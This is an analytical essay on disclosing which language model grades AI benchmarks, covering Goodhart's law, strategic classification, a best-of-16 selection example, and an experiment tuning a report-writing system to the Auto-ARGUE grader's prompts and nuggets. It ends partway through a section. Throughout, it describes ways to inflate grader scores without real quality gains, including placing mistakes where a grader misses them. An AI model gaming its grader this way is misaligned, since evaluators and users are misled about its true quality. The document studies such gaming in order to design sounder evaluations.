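# Naming the Automated Grader: Gaming, Auditability and Disclosure in AI Evaluation

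## Automated graders and what can be disclosed about them

An automated grader is a language model that scores the outputs of another AI system. Evaluators give it a prompt, some standard of a good answer, and a rule for turning its judgement into a number. Researchers mostly call this "LLM-as-a-judge", and evaluators use it for tests that require more than a single checkable answer, such as a legal memo or a research plan. Evaluators who publish these scores have to decide how much to disclose about the grader, particularly whether to name the model. Naming it helps outsiders check the scores, and also lets developers know which model will grade their systems.

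Open-ended tasks create the need for graders. A few lines of code can score a multiple-choice test by comparing the chosen letter with the key, but an open-ended task has more acceptable answers than any program can list. For such tasks, *Best Practice* recommends model graders with detailed rubrics, which are written criteria for awarding points. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union.

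People can also grade this work, but slowly. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI test built on work tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare AI deliverables with those of human experts. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the design called for nine per task for each model. With 220 tasks, that is 1,980 comparisons, or roughly 2,000 hours of expert time, per model. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the spread of automated graders to the cost of human evaluation and the difficulty of scaling it.

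### One answer, from question to score

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a set of expert-written science problems from OpenAI, includes enough published detail for a reader to follow an answer from start to finish. One of its research problems concerns phthalocyanines, ring-shaped dye molecules with nitrogen atoms bridging the ring at the meso positions. The task is to explain how changing those atoms in a nickel phthalocyanine affects the molecule's electronic structure, spectra and reactivity, and how chemists can make the change.

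The system under test replies with an essay. Wang and colleagues print a sample, which begins with the point that traditional synthesis forms the ring in a single step, making it hard to place substitutions at the meso positions. It then covers electron counts and spectra.

The evaluator's software puts the problem, the rubric and the essay into a fixed prompt and sends it to the grader, here GPT-5 set to high reasoning effort. The prompt contains instructions to grade "strictly, but fairly", to reason through each rubric item, and to follow the rubric even if it seems wrong.

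The rubric divides ten points among separate items. One item gives a full point for explaining that the one-step synthesis creates all the meso bridges at once and so leaves little control over them, half a point for mentioning the limits of the old methods without that focus, and nothing otherwise. The opening of the sample matches this closely and would probably earn the point. A second item, on nuclear magnetic resonance, gives the full point only for explaining how signals shift in the version of the ring with 16 mobile electrons. The printed part of the sample discusses shifted signals only in general terms, and the rubric doesn't settle whether that earns half a point or none. Two graders could reasonably differ, so the score may depend on which model is grading.

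The grader ends its reply with a line that gives the total, and the total becomes a result by a simple rule. Seven points or more count as a success, and Wang and colleagues average over 30 independent trials. If *p* is the number of points that a system earns on problem *i* in trial *t*, its score over *N* problems is

score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (1/30) Σₜ **1**[*p*ᵢₜ ≥ 7],

where **1**[…] equals one if the condition holds and zero if it does not. The disputed half-point on resonance makes no difference to an answer that otherwise earns four points. For an answer on 6.5 it decides everything.

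The olympiad problems in the same benchmark use a reference answer instead of a rubric. The reference is a number, a formula or a short phrase, and the grader returns "correct" or "incorrect". This leaves the grader less discretion than a rubric does, but still some. For one biology problem, the reference is "RNA polymerase elongation rate", and the grader has to decide whether a differently worded reply means the same thing.

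Other benchmarks set up their graders differently. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a test from the data company Surge AI with questions about spreadsheets, uses a grader that can open the spreadsheet and run code to check a claim. The grader marks each criterion yes or no, and an attempt passes only if every mark is yes. Each task has about eleven criteria, so one mistaken "no" can fail a correct answer. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, the grader lists only the items that an answer fails. Unlisted items pass, so an answer gets credit for any item whose failure the grader overlooks.

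All of these are absolute grading, in which the grader scores one answer against criteria. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) calls this "pointwise" grading. In pairwise grading, the grader sees two answers to the same task and picks the better one. The automated grader for GDPval compares a model's deliverable with a human expert's in this way, returning 1 if it picks the model's, 0 if it picks the human's and 0.5 for a tie. A pairwise score therefore depends on the comparison answer as well as the grader, and anyone who wants to reproduce the score needs both. It can also depend on which answer comes first, so careful evaluators run each pair in both orders.

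### What an evaluator can disclose

"Disclosing the grader" can mean several quite different things. The table sets them out roughly from least to most revealing.

| What the evaluator discloses | What a developer gains | What an outsider gains |
|---|---|---|
| That a model does the grading | Reason to expect the common habits of model graders | Reason to ask how the evaluator validated it |
| The model's family | Related models to practise on | A first check for conflicts of interest |
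| The exact version | The same model to practise on, if it is on sale | A way to rerun the grading and to notice a change of version |
| The prompt | Practice runs closer to the official ones | A chance to find flaws in the instructions |
| The rubric | The features that earn points on each task | The means to regrade answers by hand |
| The reference answers | The answers themselves | A chance to find wrong answers in the key |
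| Query access | The official grader's scores before the test | A way to probe for errors with planted answers |
| The weights | Unlimited private queries, and a way to calculate which changes raise the score | A copy that no provider can alter or retire |

Of the items in the table, only the model family and exact version describe the grader's identity. A product name alone, such as "GPT-5", is more specific than the family but less specific than the exact version, since a provider can update a model and keep its name.

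Evaluators can disclose these things in any order. Garre and colleagues released the grader's instructions, named the agent software that runs it, and published three tasks in full while holding back the other 67. Their paper does not name the grading model. Patwardhan and colleagues did nearly the opposite. They trained a private grading model, described it only as "based on GPT-5-high", and offered it as a public grading service, so outsiders could get its scores without having the model.

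Query access means being able to submit outputs to the grader and see its scores before the official test. With the GDPval service, the evaluator granted it deliberately. An evaluator can also grant something close to it by accident, by naming a model that anyone can pay to use. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) studied 21 models as graders and listed their April 2026 prices, which ranged from $0.15 to $5.00 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text). If each grading took 5,000 input tokens, 10,000 practice gradings would cost between $7.50 and $250, plus the cost of the output, which can be much larger for a grader that reasons at length. This is a negligible expense for a company that trains AI models.

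This kind of access is approximate. The developer still has to guess the prompt and write practice rubrics, and may choose different settings, so the practice scores will differ from the official ones by an unknown amount. But the developer gets this access as soon as the evaluator publishes the grader's name. Some of the 21 models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-oss 120B, have public weights, so naming one of them gives the developer what is listed in the last row of the table as well as the third.

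Outside developers cannot query a private fine-tuned model (one trained further for a narrower purpose), even if they know its name. If the evaluator also discloses which public model it started from, developers can practise on that model, though how closely it matches the real grader is an empirical question. The effect of a policy on naming graders therefore depends heavily on whether the named model is publicly available.

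### How knowledge of a grader gets into a system

Gaming means raising the grader's score without a matching rise in the quality that the score is meant to measure, whether or not anyone intends it. Suppose that a developer changes a system, that the grader's score *S* rises by Δ*S*, and that quality on the same scale rises by Δ*Q*. Then

Δ*S* = Δ*Q* + score inflation,

and gaming is the case where the inflation is above zero. Nobody observes *Q* directly. Evaluators estimate it, usually with human experts, and the rise in *S* alone cannot tell them how much of the gain is real. Tuning to a grader can produce real improvement as well, since a good grader rewards good answers. There are five routes by which the tuning can happen.

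A developer can rewrite answers to suit a particular grader, which takes intent. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) describes a system that writes an answer from documents it finds, then uses knowledge of how the grader decides to filter and rewrite sentences until the grader would approve each one that remains. The paper distinguishes knowledge of the grader's prompts from knowledge of its "nuggets", the short facts that a good answer should contain.

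**Choosing among candidates.** A system drafts several answers and keeps the one that a grader scores highest, or a developer trains several variants of a model and releases the one that does best. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 pick the best of four drafts. Human experts compared the results, so the test was independent of GPT-5. If the GDPval automated grader had compared them instead, a model derived from GPT-5 would have been judging GPT-5's selections. This kind of overlap can easily happen unintentionally, because a developer may use a popular model for in-house comparisons without knowing that an outside benchmark uses the same one.

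**Training on the grader's scores.** In reinforcement learning, a developer adjusts a model to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and an automated grader can supply the scores. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) report on a firm that builds AI coaching for workplaces and was considering this step. They warn that the system could learn the evaluation's rules of thumb instead of effective coaching. Here too, the grader used in training can overlap with an official grader by coincidence.

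Training a model on text the grader wrote can inflate the model's score because of self-preference, the tendency of a grader to score its own outputs, or those of its model family, too highly. Of the routes to an inflated score, this is the hardest to notice. It requires no intent, since developers often train one model on the outputs of another, and model-written text also reaches training data through the open web.

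Dietz and colleagues discuss Umbrela, an open-source tool that prompts a commercial language model to judge whether a document is relevant to a search query. A search developer can use the same tool to reorder results, with no intent to cheat, because users want relevant results. If the evaluator then grades the search engine with Umbrela, the tool is judging a ranking it helped produce. Dietz and colleagues compare this with BM25, an old formula that ranks documents by keywords. If BM25's top ten results defined what counts as relevant, BM25 would get a perfect score on its top ten.

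The last example is a pure case of circularity, the use of the same model, prompt or rubric both to build a system and to grade it. Circularity can also enter through the rubric. In *Xpertbench* (2026), either Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted each rubric before human experts reviewed and weighted it. A system built on the model that drafted a rubric might be more likely to include what the rubric rewards, whichever model does the grading.

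Four of the five routes can operate without intent, so withholding the grader's name does not close them. It may even keep them open, because a developer who wants to avoid an overlap has to know what to avoid. Surge AI's dataset card for GDP.xlsx asks others not to use its tasks and rubrics for training, distillation or the selection of model variants, but this does not prevent tuning to the same grader on other tasks. Dietz and colleagues recommend that evaluators reserve a model for grading that no tested system contains, and that they hide the grader's identity and prompt from developers. Following both recommendations would in practice require developers to tell the evaluator which models their systems contain.

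### What outsiders need the name for

The most obvious use of disclosing details about an automated grader is to help others reproduce its scores. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep both the grader's and the tested model's logs, and to record the model version, provider and scoring settings. Even with these records, a rerun may not match exactly, because some variation remains even when the provider's randomness setting is zero.

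A reproducible score can still be wrong. Norman and colleagues point out that a grader that always preferred the first of two answers would agree with itself perfectly and be as biased as possible. Outsiders also need to find errors, and the rubric and the answers may be more useful for this than the grader's name, since a human expert can regrade with them. But the expert would need the official grader, or at least its logs, to trace a disagreement to the model, the prompt or chance.

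Naming the grader also exposes conflicts of interest. GPT-5 graded nine models for FrontierScience, six from OpenAI, including GPT-5 itself, and three from competitors. Readers who know this can ask whether the grader may favour OpenAI's models. Wang and colleagues also disclose that task selection discarded some tasks OpenAI's internal models had solved, so they expect the benchmark to be biased against those models. It is unclear how far the two effects offset each other, but readers who did not know the grader's name would be aware of only the second.

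Finally, providers update or retire the models used as graders, sometimes without notice, as Dietz and colleagues warn. On a leaderboard that adds systems over many months, a silent change would put early and late entries on different scales. *MA-Bench* froze its grader before grading any entry and repeated the grading with a second one from another provider. Garre and colleagues state that they used the same model and instructions to grade every attempt, and they plan to add new systems as these appear. If the provider retires that model, Surge AI will have to replace it, and readers who were never told which model it was will depend on Surge AI to disclose the change.

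## Why a named grader may become a target

The argument for withholding a grader's name is an application of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The link between a grader's scores and the quality of answers is a regularity of this kind. It may hold well for answers that nobody wrote with the grader in mind, and weaken once developers aim at the score. To get from there to a reason for hiding the name, one needs four premises:

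1. Developers gain from high scores.
2. Knowing which model does the grading makes it cheaper to tune a system to it.
3. The grader makes errors that a developer can exploit.
4. Those errors are peculiar to this grader, so tuning to a different one would miss most of them.

Few people would dispute that developers gain from a high place on a leaderboard. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the NeurIPS 2026 conference, lists market position, investment and regulatory attention among the rewards. Naming the grader makes it cheaper to tune a system to that grader, at least when the named model is on public sale. Every grader of open-ended work also makes some errors, which such tuning could exploit.

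Most of the argument depends on a premise that is easy to overlook, which is that the errors are specific to one grader. If every available grader overrates long answers, developers will pad their answers whether or not they know the grader's name. The other three premises only establish that scores will be inflated, but a decision about disclosure depends on how much publishing the name adds to that inflation.

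### Four ways for a score to come apart from quality

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, all of which can occur in grading.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors in the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model treats the measure as the goal plus random noise, so the top scorer probably has both a high true value and a favourable error. A developer who drafts several answers and keeps the top scorer will tend to keep one that the grader scored too high, perhaps by giving a full point where the rubric supports half. They consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is also the easiest variant to correct for. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on agents that are part of the world they reason about, suggests using Bayes' rule, which here means lowering a high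 score by the amount that error probably contributed.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes outputs into a region where the earlier relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. The measure may have been a simplification that was accurate only over the observed range, or the relationship itself may change, as when a wind gauge under-reads above its design limit. Suppose evaluators checked a grader on essays with up to 20 citations and found that essays with more citations were better. A system trained against that grader might start writing essays with 200, and nobody would know whether the pattern still held. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

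Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of optimising against a model used as a proxy for true quality, uses answer length as its example. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be longer. If the grader has learned to reward length, a developer can raise the score by adding words that convey no information.

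In adversarial Goodhart, a second party with its own goals acts knowing how the measure will be used. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the (possibly apocryphal) story of British officials in India who encouraged people to breed cobras by paying for dead ones. In grading, a developer might train a system to put its mistakes where a grader that lists only failures, like the one in *MA-Bench*, tends to miss them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not cover this case because its models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and the paper warns that its results may break down with more capable models.

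The grader's name matters more for some kinds of gaming than for others. Anyone can guess that a model grader will score longer answers higher, so padding does not require knowing the name. Selecting for one particular grader's favorable errors does require it, or at least access to a similar grader. Adversarial attacks probably depend on the grader's prompt as much as on the model.

### Picking the best of 16 answers

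In a numerical example of the regressional model, the quality of a system's answers to a question has a standard deviation of 1, and the grader's error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and the score is their sum. The developer drafts 16 answers, scores them with the official grader and submits the one with the highest score.

The standard deviation of the score is √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.118, and the highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. The submitted answer therefore scores about 1.97 higher than a typical draft. Quality accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in scores, and so for 80% of the increase. About 1.58 of the increase is therefore better quality, and the other 0.39 is score inflation.

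Now suppose the evaluator hides the grader and the developer selects with an equally accurate substitute. Quality still rises by 1.58, but the official score is inflated by *ρ* × 0.39, where *ρ* is the correlation between the two graders' errors.

| Grader used to pick the answer | Gain in quality | Inflation of official score | Total gain in official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official grader | 1.58 | 0.39 | 1.97 |
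| Substitute, errors correlated at 0.8 | 1.58 | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| Substitute, errors correlated at 0.2 | 1.58 | 0.08 | 1.66 |
| Substitute with errors twice as large, correlated at 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.75 |

Hiding the grader's name therefore helps only to the extent that graders make different errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, hiding the name removes four fifths of the score inflation, but at 0.8 it removes only one fifth. Which correlation is more realistic is an empirical question, and experiments have measured how far answers tuned to one grader also raise scores from others.

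The last row is less intuitive because hiding the name makes the outcome worse. The developer falls back on a poorer grader that exaggerates the official grader's errors, so the submitted answer has lower quality and more inflation.

For an equally accurate grader, 0.39 is an upper limit. The developer would reach it only if the practice grading reproduced the official errors exactly, and knowing the grader's name does not ensure that. Some errors also change from one run to the next, and the developer cannot exploit these through selection because the official run will produce new ones.

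The effect on rankings also depends on who else is tuning. If every developer picks from 16 drafts with the named grader, all scores are 0.39 too high and the ranking doesn't change. But if one developer does this while a rival uses an equally good grader with unrelated errors, the first gains a lead of 0.39 without being any better. Publishing the name could narrow this gap, since it gives every developer an advantage that one might otherwise have had alone, by luck or inside information.

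### What the example leaves out

When errors are normally distributed, more selection always brings more quality. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts would raise the score by 3.62, of which 2.90 is quality, and the inflated share stays at one fifth. This result depends on the shape of the error distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on how common very large discrepancies between measure and goal are. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it does harm.

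A rare fault in the grader can make a larger search produce worse answers. Suppose the grader in the example also adds ten points to one answer in a hundred, regardless of quality. Among 16 drafts there is usually no such answer, and the expected gain in quality is still about 1.35. With 100 drafts, at least one usually receives the extra points, and an answer that does always gets the top score. The expected gain in quality falls to about 0.98 while the score rises, so a developer who looked only at scores would think the larger search had gone very well.

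More seriously, the example leaves out training. Selection only chooses among answers the system already writes, which probably resemble those on which the evaluator checked the grader. Training changes what the system writes, and many rounds of reward can push its outputs well outside the checked range. We have no reason to expect the grader's errors on those outputs to be the same size, or to be equally correlated with another grader's. Two graders might disagree completely about strange text, or they might share an error that ordinary answers had not revealed. The example may therefore greatly understate how much a determined developer could gain from knowing the grader, and it cannot show how much of that gain would remain if the grader's name were hidden.

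### Games between evaluators and those they evaluate

The example also assumes that developers' behaviour is fixed, but the evaluator's policy is likely to change it. Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game in which a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting candidates, and a player called Contestant may then alter an application at some cost. Jury wants its decisions to match the candidates' original merits. For instance, if a school admits children by the number of books at home, parents can buy books that nobody will read.

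Jury defends against gaming by raising the bar. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which candidates range from 1 to 100, those at 50 or above are qualified, and each step up costs a third of what acceptance is worth. Jury sets the bar at 52. A candidate at 49 stays put because reaching the bar would cost as much as acceptance is worth. Candidates at 50 and 51 move up to 52 and are accepted. Every decision is correct even though the rule is public, but the qualified candidates at 50 and 51 bear a cost only to clear the raised bar.

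Hardt and colleagues show how to compute near-optimal rules of this kind when the cost of a change is separable, meaning roughly that it equals an amount that depends on the new state minus an amount that depends on the old one. For arbitrary costs, even an approximate solution can be computationally intractable. The main assumption is that Jury knows the costs. An evaluator could in principle raise a pass mark by the number of points that tuning can add, but would first have to know that number. In a test on review spam from a Brazilian social network, the method beat a standard classifier even with somewhat inaccurate costs. It is less useful for a leaderboard that ranks systems, because there is no pass mark to raise.

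If Jury hides the rule instead, candidates respond to their own estimate of it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that Jury no longer knows how candidates will respond, and that correcting for manipulation as if they knew the rule can backfire. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) calls the resulting difference in prediction error the "price of opacity", which can be positive or negative. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers repeated decisions in which people respond to a weighted average of past rules, much as developers might tune to last year's grader. In some cases, hiding the current rule multiplies the worst-case bound on Jury's mistakes by 1/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* sets the weighting of the past, so the bound is ten times larger at *γ* = 0.9.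 The analysis assumes that some available rule makes no mistakes, which is implausible for essay grading.

There are also options between publishing a rule and hiding it. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) finds that full opacity is not always in the system's interest, and suggests that regulators limit ambiguity without banning it. Braverman and Garg let whoever sets the rule publish several rules and promise to draw one at random after candidates have acted. In their smallest example, half the candidates are qualified, and the rest can pass for qualified with effort worth half the value of acceptance. Any fixed rule gets 50% of decisions right, because the unqualified either copy the qualified or get the same decision without copying. Suppose instead that the lottery accepts everyone who looks qualified and gives everyone else a 50% chance. Copying then adds only as much expected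 value as the effort it takes, so nobody copies, and accuracy rises to 75%.

The result holds only if Jury commits to the lottery, because once nobody has copied, Jury would do better to reject everyone who looks unqualified. Braverman and Garg prove that every lottery that beats the best fixed rule creates this temptation, provided that candidates differ in a single feature and costs meet some simple conditions.

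An evaluator could imitate the lottery by naming five graders and drawing one after submissions close. In the best-of-16 example, a developer would naturally respond by selecting on the average score of all five. If the graders' errors are independent, inflation falls from 0.39 to 0.09, and the quality gain rises to 1.72 because the average measures quality more accurately than any one grader. If their errors correlate at 0.8, inflation is still 0.34. Like hiding a grader's name, disclosing a pool therefore works well only if the graders' errors are not strongly correlated, but it also lets outsiders examine every grader in the pool.

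**Opaque weights.** Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they could not know which part the examiners would test. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses a similar idea with an employer and a worker who has two tasks. Only the worker knows which task is easier for them. Under any transparent pay scheme that is linear in performance, the employer cannot get workers of both types, those who find the first task easier and those who find the second easier, to put effort into both tasks. If the employer instead commits to choosing randomly between two sets of weights for the tasks, the worker balances effort across them as insurance.

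The opaque scheme does better when, for example, the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other. It does worse if the worker has no private information, if the employer has little need for balance, or if the worker is not risk-averse enough. It is doubtful that AI developers are risk-averse enough, since a company that can test many variants and publicise the best result might welcome an unpredictable grader. The employer also hides something closer to a rubric's weights than to an examiner's name.

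**When tuning is improvement.** Hardt and colleagues treat every change a candidate makes as worthless. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) drop this assumption in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* Their evaluator sees only features, such as a student's test and homework marks, while the student divides a fixed amount of effort between studying, cheating on the test and copying homework.

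Suppose an hour of study adds two points to both marks, while an hour of cheating adds three points to the test mark and an hour of copying adds three to the other. With equal weights, study raises the average by two points and either shortcut raises it by 1.5, so the student studies. If the test counts for 90%, cheating adds 2.7 points, so the student cheats. If each shortcut instead adds five points, an hour of each adds five points to both marks, while two hours of study add only four, so no choice of weights makes studying worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, an evaluator can induce the desired effort exactly when the student cannot convert it into some other effort that yields better features, and that a linear rule suffices whenever any reasonable rule does. The evaluator must, however, know how effort turns into features.

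For automated grading, this suggests improving what the grader measures. Padding an answer may raise its rubric score, but it won't help the answer pass a separate check that its cited sources exist. If honest work is the easiest way to do well on both, the evaluator can publish everything. Pass marks need particular care, because *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds that people just below a threshold prefer easy manipulation with an uncertain result to harder improvement with a certain one. On FrontierScience, this would apply to a system whose answers tend to fall just short of the pass mark.

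Hiding the rule can also hinder real improvement. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) models two groups who infer a hidden scoring rule from their peers' results. A group learns nothing about features on which its members do not vary, so the groups estimate the rule differently. One group's true quality can fall even if the rule is designed to maximise total improvement. The model assumes that both the rule and true quality are linear, and that people change only what they have evidence about. A developer with hundreds of past scores would similarly know much more about a hidden grader than a newcomer. Kleinberg and Raghavan make the related objection that secrecy favours insiders. This applies with some force when an AI company runs a benchmark on which its own models compete.

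Truong and colleagues' model is the closest to AI evaluation. In it, an evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and a developer decides what to train for. They prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best outcome for society, since the developer has no reason to train for anything else. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a private set, the developer trains for whatever it believes might come up. The gap between those beliefs and the tasks' real importance then sets an upper limit on the loss to society.

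A score from a single task is very noisy, but using more tasks reveals more of the task set. After *m* observed tasks from a universe of *F*, the bound on the loss grows in proportion to *m*/(*m* + *F*). With 400 tasks in the universe and 32 revealed per round, the bound reaches 44% of its ceiling after ten rounds. With four per round it reaches 9%, but the variance of each score is roughly eight times as large. Truong and colleagues find that an evaluator can counteract the leakage by continually correcting gaps in the task set. Their simulations on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark show the same pattern.

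Developers in this model really improve at whatever the evaluator measures, and there are no grading errors to exploit. The result therefore supports hiding tasks but doesn't address hiding graders. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, a companion paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, concludes that most of the models support using opacity and randomness against gaming, and proposes private content with public design. That seems a fair summary of the work on lotteries and opaque weights, but it pays too little attention to the results in which a hidden rule hurts the party hiding it.

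### How far a grader resembles a cipher

Security engineers have a standard objection to this kind of secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, as long as the key stays secret. A design is hard to keep secret and, unlike a key, hard to replace. Publishing it also lets friendly experts look for flaws. By this reasoning, an evaluation is unsound if it depends on keeping the grader's identity secret.

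The point about leaks applies here too. Hardt and colleagues make it about classifiers, and add that outsiders can often learn a hidden rule from its decisions. Withholding a grader's name also hides little, because few models are good enough for the job. Norman and colleagues tested 21, and running practice gradings on all of them would be cheap for an AI company. A developer with some officially scored answers might find out which candidate reproduces the scores best, or could tune to all 21 at once. Tuning to all 21 is less of a worry, since it mostly rewards quality and the errors that the models share.

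The analogy with cryptography fails because a grading model has no equivalent of a secret key. An attacker who knows everything about a good cipher except the key still cannot break it, but a developer who has the grading model can look for its errors directly. The evaluator can switch to another model, but must then validate it against human experts and accept that its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. The new model may also share many of the old one's faults. Publicity is less helpful for fixing faults, too, because cryptographers can fix a flawed design, while an evaluator who rents a commercial model can only change the prompt or the rubric, or add a second check.

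An evaluator can replace the test items. New questions come with new rubrics and answers, so a developer who knows the grader still cannot know what will earn points on a particular task. Withholding most of GDP.xlsx's tasks protects it in this way whether or not Surge AI names the grader. But new items are expensive when experts have to write them, and they protect only item-specific information. A grader that scores confident prose too highly will do so on next year's questions too. Drawing a grader at random from a published pool is easier to repeat, because the evaluator can do it for each round at almost no cost, but it protects only against errors that the graders in the pool do not share.

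## Experiments that give developers part of the grader's information

An evaluator cannot work out from theory how many points a developer gains from a particular disclosure. *Insider Knowledge* comes closest to measuring this. In that experiment, information-retrieval researchers gave one system different parts of the information about its grader and recorded how much the system's scores rose. They tested general knowledge of the evaluation, the grader's prompts, and the facts the grader looks for. They did not test the grader's name separately, so the results are only indirect evidence about the effect of naming the grader.

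### The task, the grader and the system

In this task, a user sends a request and some background, and the system searches a document collection and writes a report on what it finds, with citations. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

Evaluators can score such a report against a list of nuggets. In this experiment, each nugget is a factual question with one or more acceptable answers. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, one nugget is "What do the RoundUp lawsuits allege?" A report covers this nugget if at least one of its sentences gives an acceptable answer.

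*On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024) set out this way of scoring under the name ARGUE. Auto-ARGUE is an open-source program that does the scoring with a language model, here Llama 3.3 70B. It takes each sentence of the report and asks the model whether the sentence covers a nugget and, with a separate prompt, whether the cited document supports the sentence. The two most important scores are

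nugget recall = nuggets covered / all nuggets,

citation support = citations that support their sentence / all citations.

Auto-ARGUE also reports nugget density, the number of covered nuggets per sentence, and the share of sentences that cover any nugget.

The test used 19 report requests from the 2024 NeuCLIR track at TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, where research teams submit systems for a common evaluation. The collection holds ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Persian, with English translations. TREC's assessors read relevant documents in the original languages and wrote 10 to 20 nuggets per request without help from a language model. The team wanted human-written nuggets because a good RAG system can often reproduce those written by a language model. They found no other public RAG benchmark that met this condition.

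The system under test is Crucible, which also runs on Llama 3.3 70B. It retrieves documents, writes its own nuggets from them, and looks for a passage that answers each one. It condenses each passage into a sentence, cites the document, and keeps the sentences it is most confident in. On the Roundup request, one of Crucible's nuggets was the question of how many cases Bayer had lost. Crucible's answer also mentioned what the plaintiffs alleged, so it covered the assessors' nugget as well. Crucible also correctly guessed one of the assessors' nuggets, which was about how much the court ordered Bayer to pay a plaintiff named Dewayne Johnson.

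### What each leak was worth

The table gives the main results. "Gold nuggets" are the ones that the assessors wrote.

| What the developer knows | How the experiment tests it | Effect on Auto-ARGUE's scores |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluation framework and its measures | Crucible against GINGER, a system built for a different evaluation | 16% to 100% higher, depending on the measure |
| The grader's prompts | Crucible with and without a filter that uses them | Citation support 18% to 20% higher |
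| The gold nuggets | Crucible with gold nuggets in place of its own | Nugget recall 44% to 59% higher |
| The prompts and the gold nuggets | Both changes together | 0.97 to 0.99 on all four measures |

The comparison between frameworks is the least convincing, because Crucible and GINGER differ in much more than what their developers knew. GINGER clusters passages and summarises the clusters. Its released version doesn't produce citations, so the team had to add some before scoring it. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on Crucible's design, attributes Crucible's lead over GINGER to the nugget-first design, whereas *Insider Knowledge* attributes such a lead to knowledge of the evaluation. Both explanations may be partly right, but this comparison can't separate them.

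The companion paper also includes BulletPoints, an entry its developers built for the NeuCLIR track and therefore with the same framework in mind. BulletPoints scored 0.835 on citation support, against 0.595 for basic Crucible and 0.450 for GINGER. The 0.240 gap between BulletPoints and Crucible, both built for this evaluation, is larger than the 0.145 gap between Crucible and GINGER, which is supposed to show the value of knowing about the evaluation.

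To test the effect of knowing the grader's prompts, *Insider Knowledge* compared Crucible with and without an added filter, which is a much better design. The filter runs each candidate sentence through Auto-ARGUE's own citation check and discards those that fail. It raised citation support by 18% to 20%, or by 24% to 33% when it also required the source passage to cover the intended nugget. Filtering for nugget coverage raised nugget density by 11% to 140% and the share of relevant sentences by 3% to 7%. Nugget recall mostly fell, as expected, because the filter can only delete sentences. The paper calls the evidence on prompts a "weak signal" overall.

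The signal may be stronger than it appeared in the main study, where a bug caused Crucible's prompts for extracting sentences to run without their instructions. With the bug fixed, Dietz and colleagues report that adding both of Auto-ARGUE's checks raised citation support by 57%, from 0.595 to 0.932. The gain was nearly as large with two other search methods. The 57% gain is about the same size as the gain from the gold nuggets, but on a different measure, so the ranking of the leaks is less certain than it appears in the table.

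It is also unclear how much of this gain comes from the grader's prompts. The filter ran them on the grader's model, so Crucible had something close to query access to the grader, though without the gold nuggets. The experiment did not test a version of Crucible that checks its citations with its own prompt. A developer who knew nothing about Auto-ARGUE might well add such a check, and it might produce much of the same improvement.

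*Insider Knowledge* regards a leak of the gold nuggets as the most serious threat to validity, and recommends that platforms keep such material away from developers. The experiment simulates the extreme case, in which the system has the exact list. The resulting reports may be better answers to those 19 requests, since the assessors chose the nuggets as the facts a good report should contain. But the score no longer measures whether the system can work out for itself what belongs in a report.

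Knowing which model does the grading would not give a developer these nuggets. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on generating nuggets automatically, points out that Auto-ARGUE was only partly automated in its published validation, because people had written the nuggets. If a language model instead drafts the nuggets and people only filter them, a developer who knows the drafting model can ask it for nuggets on the same topic and expect some overlap. For an evaluator who works this way, the name of the drafting model may be more sensitive than the name of the grading model.

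### Whether people saw the improvement

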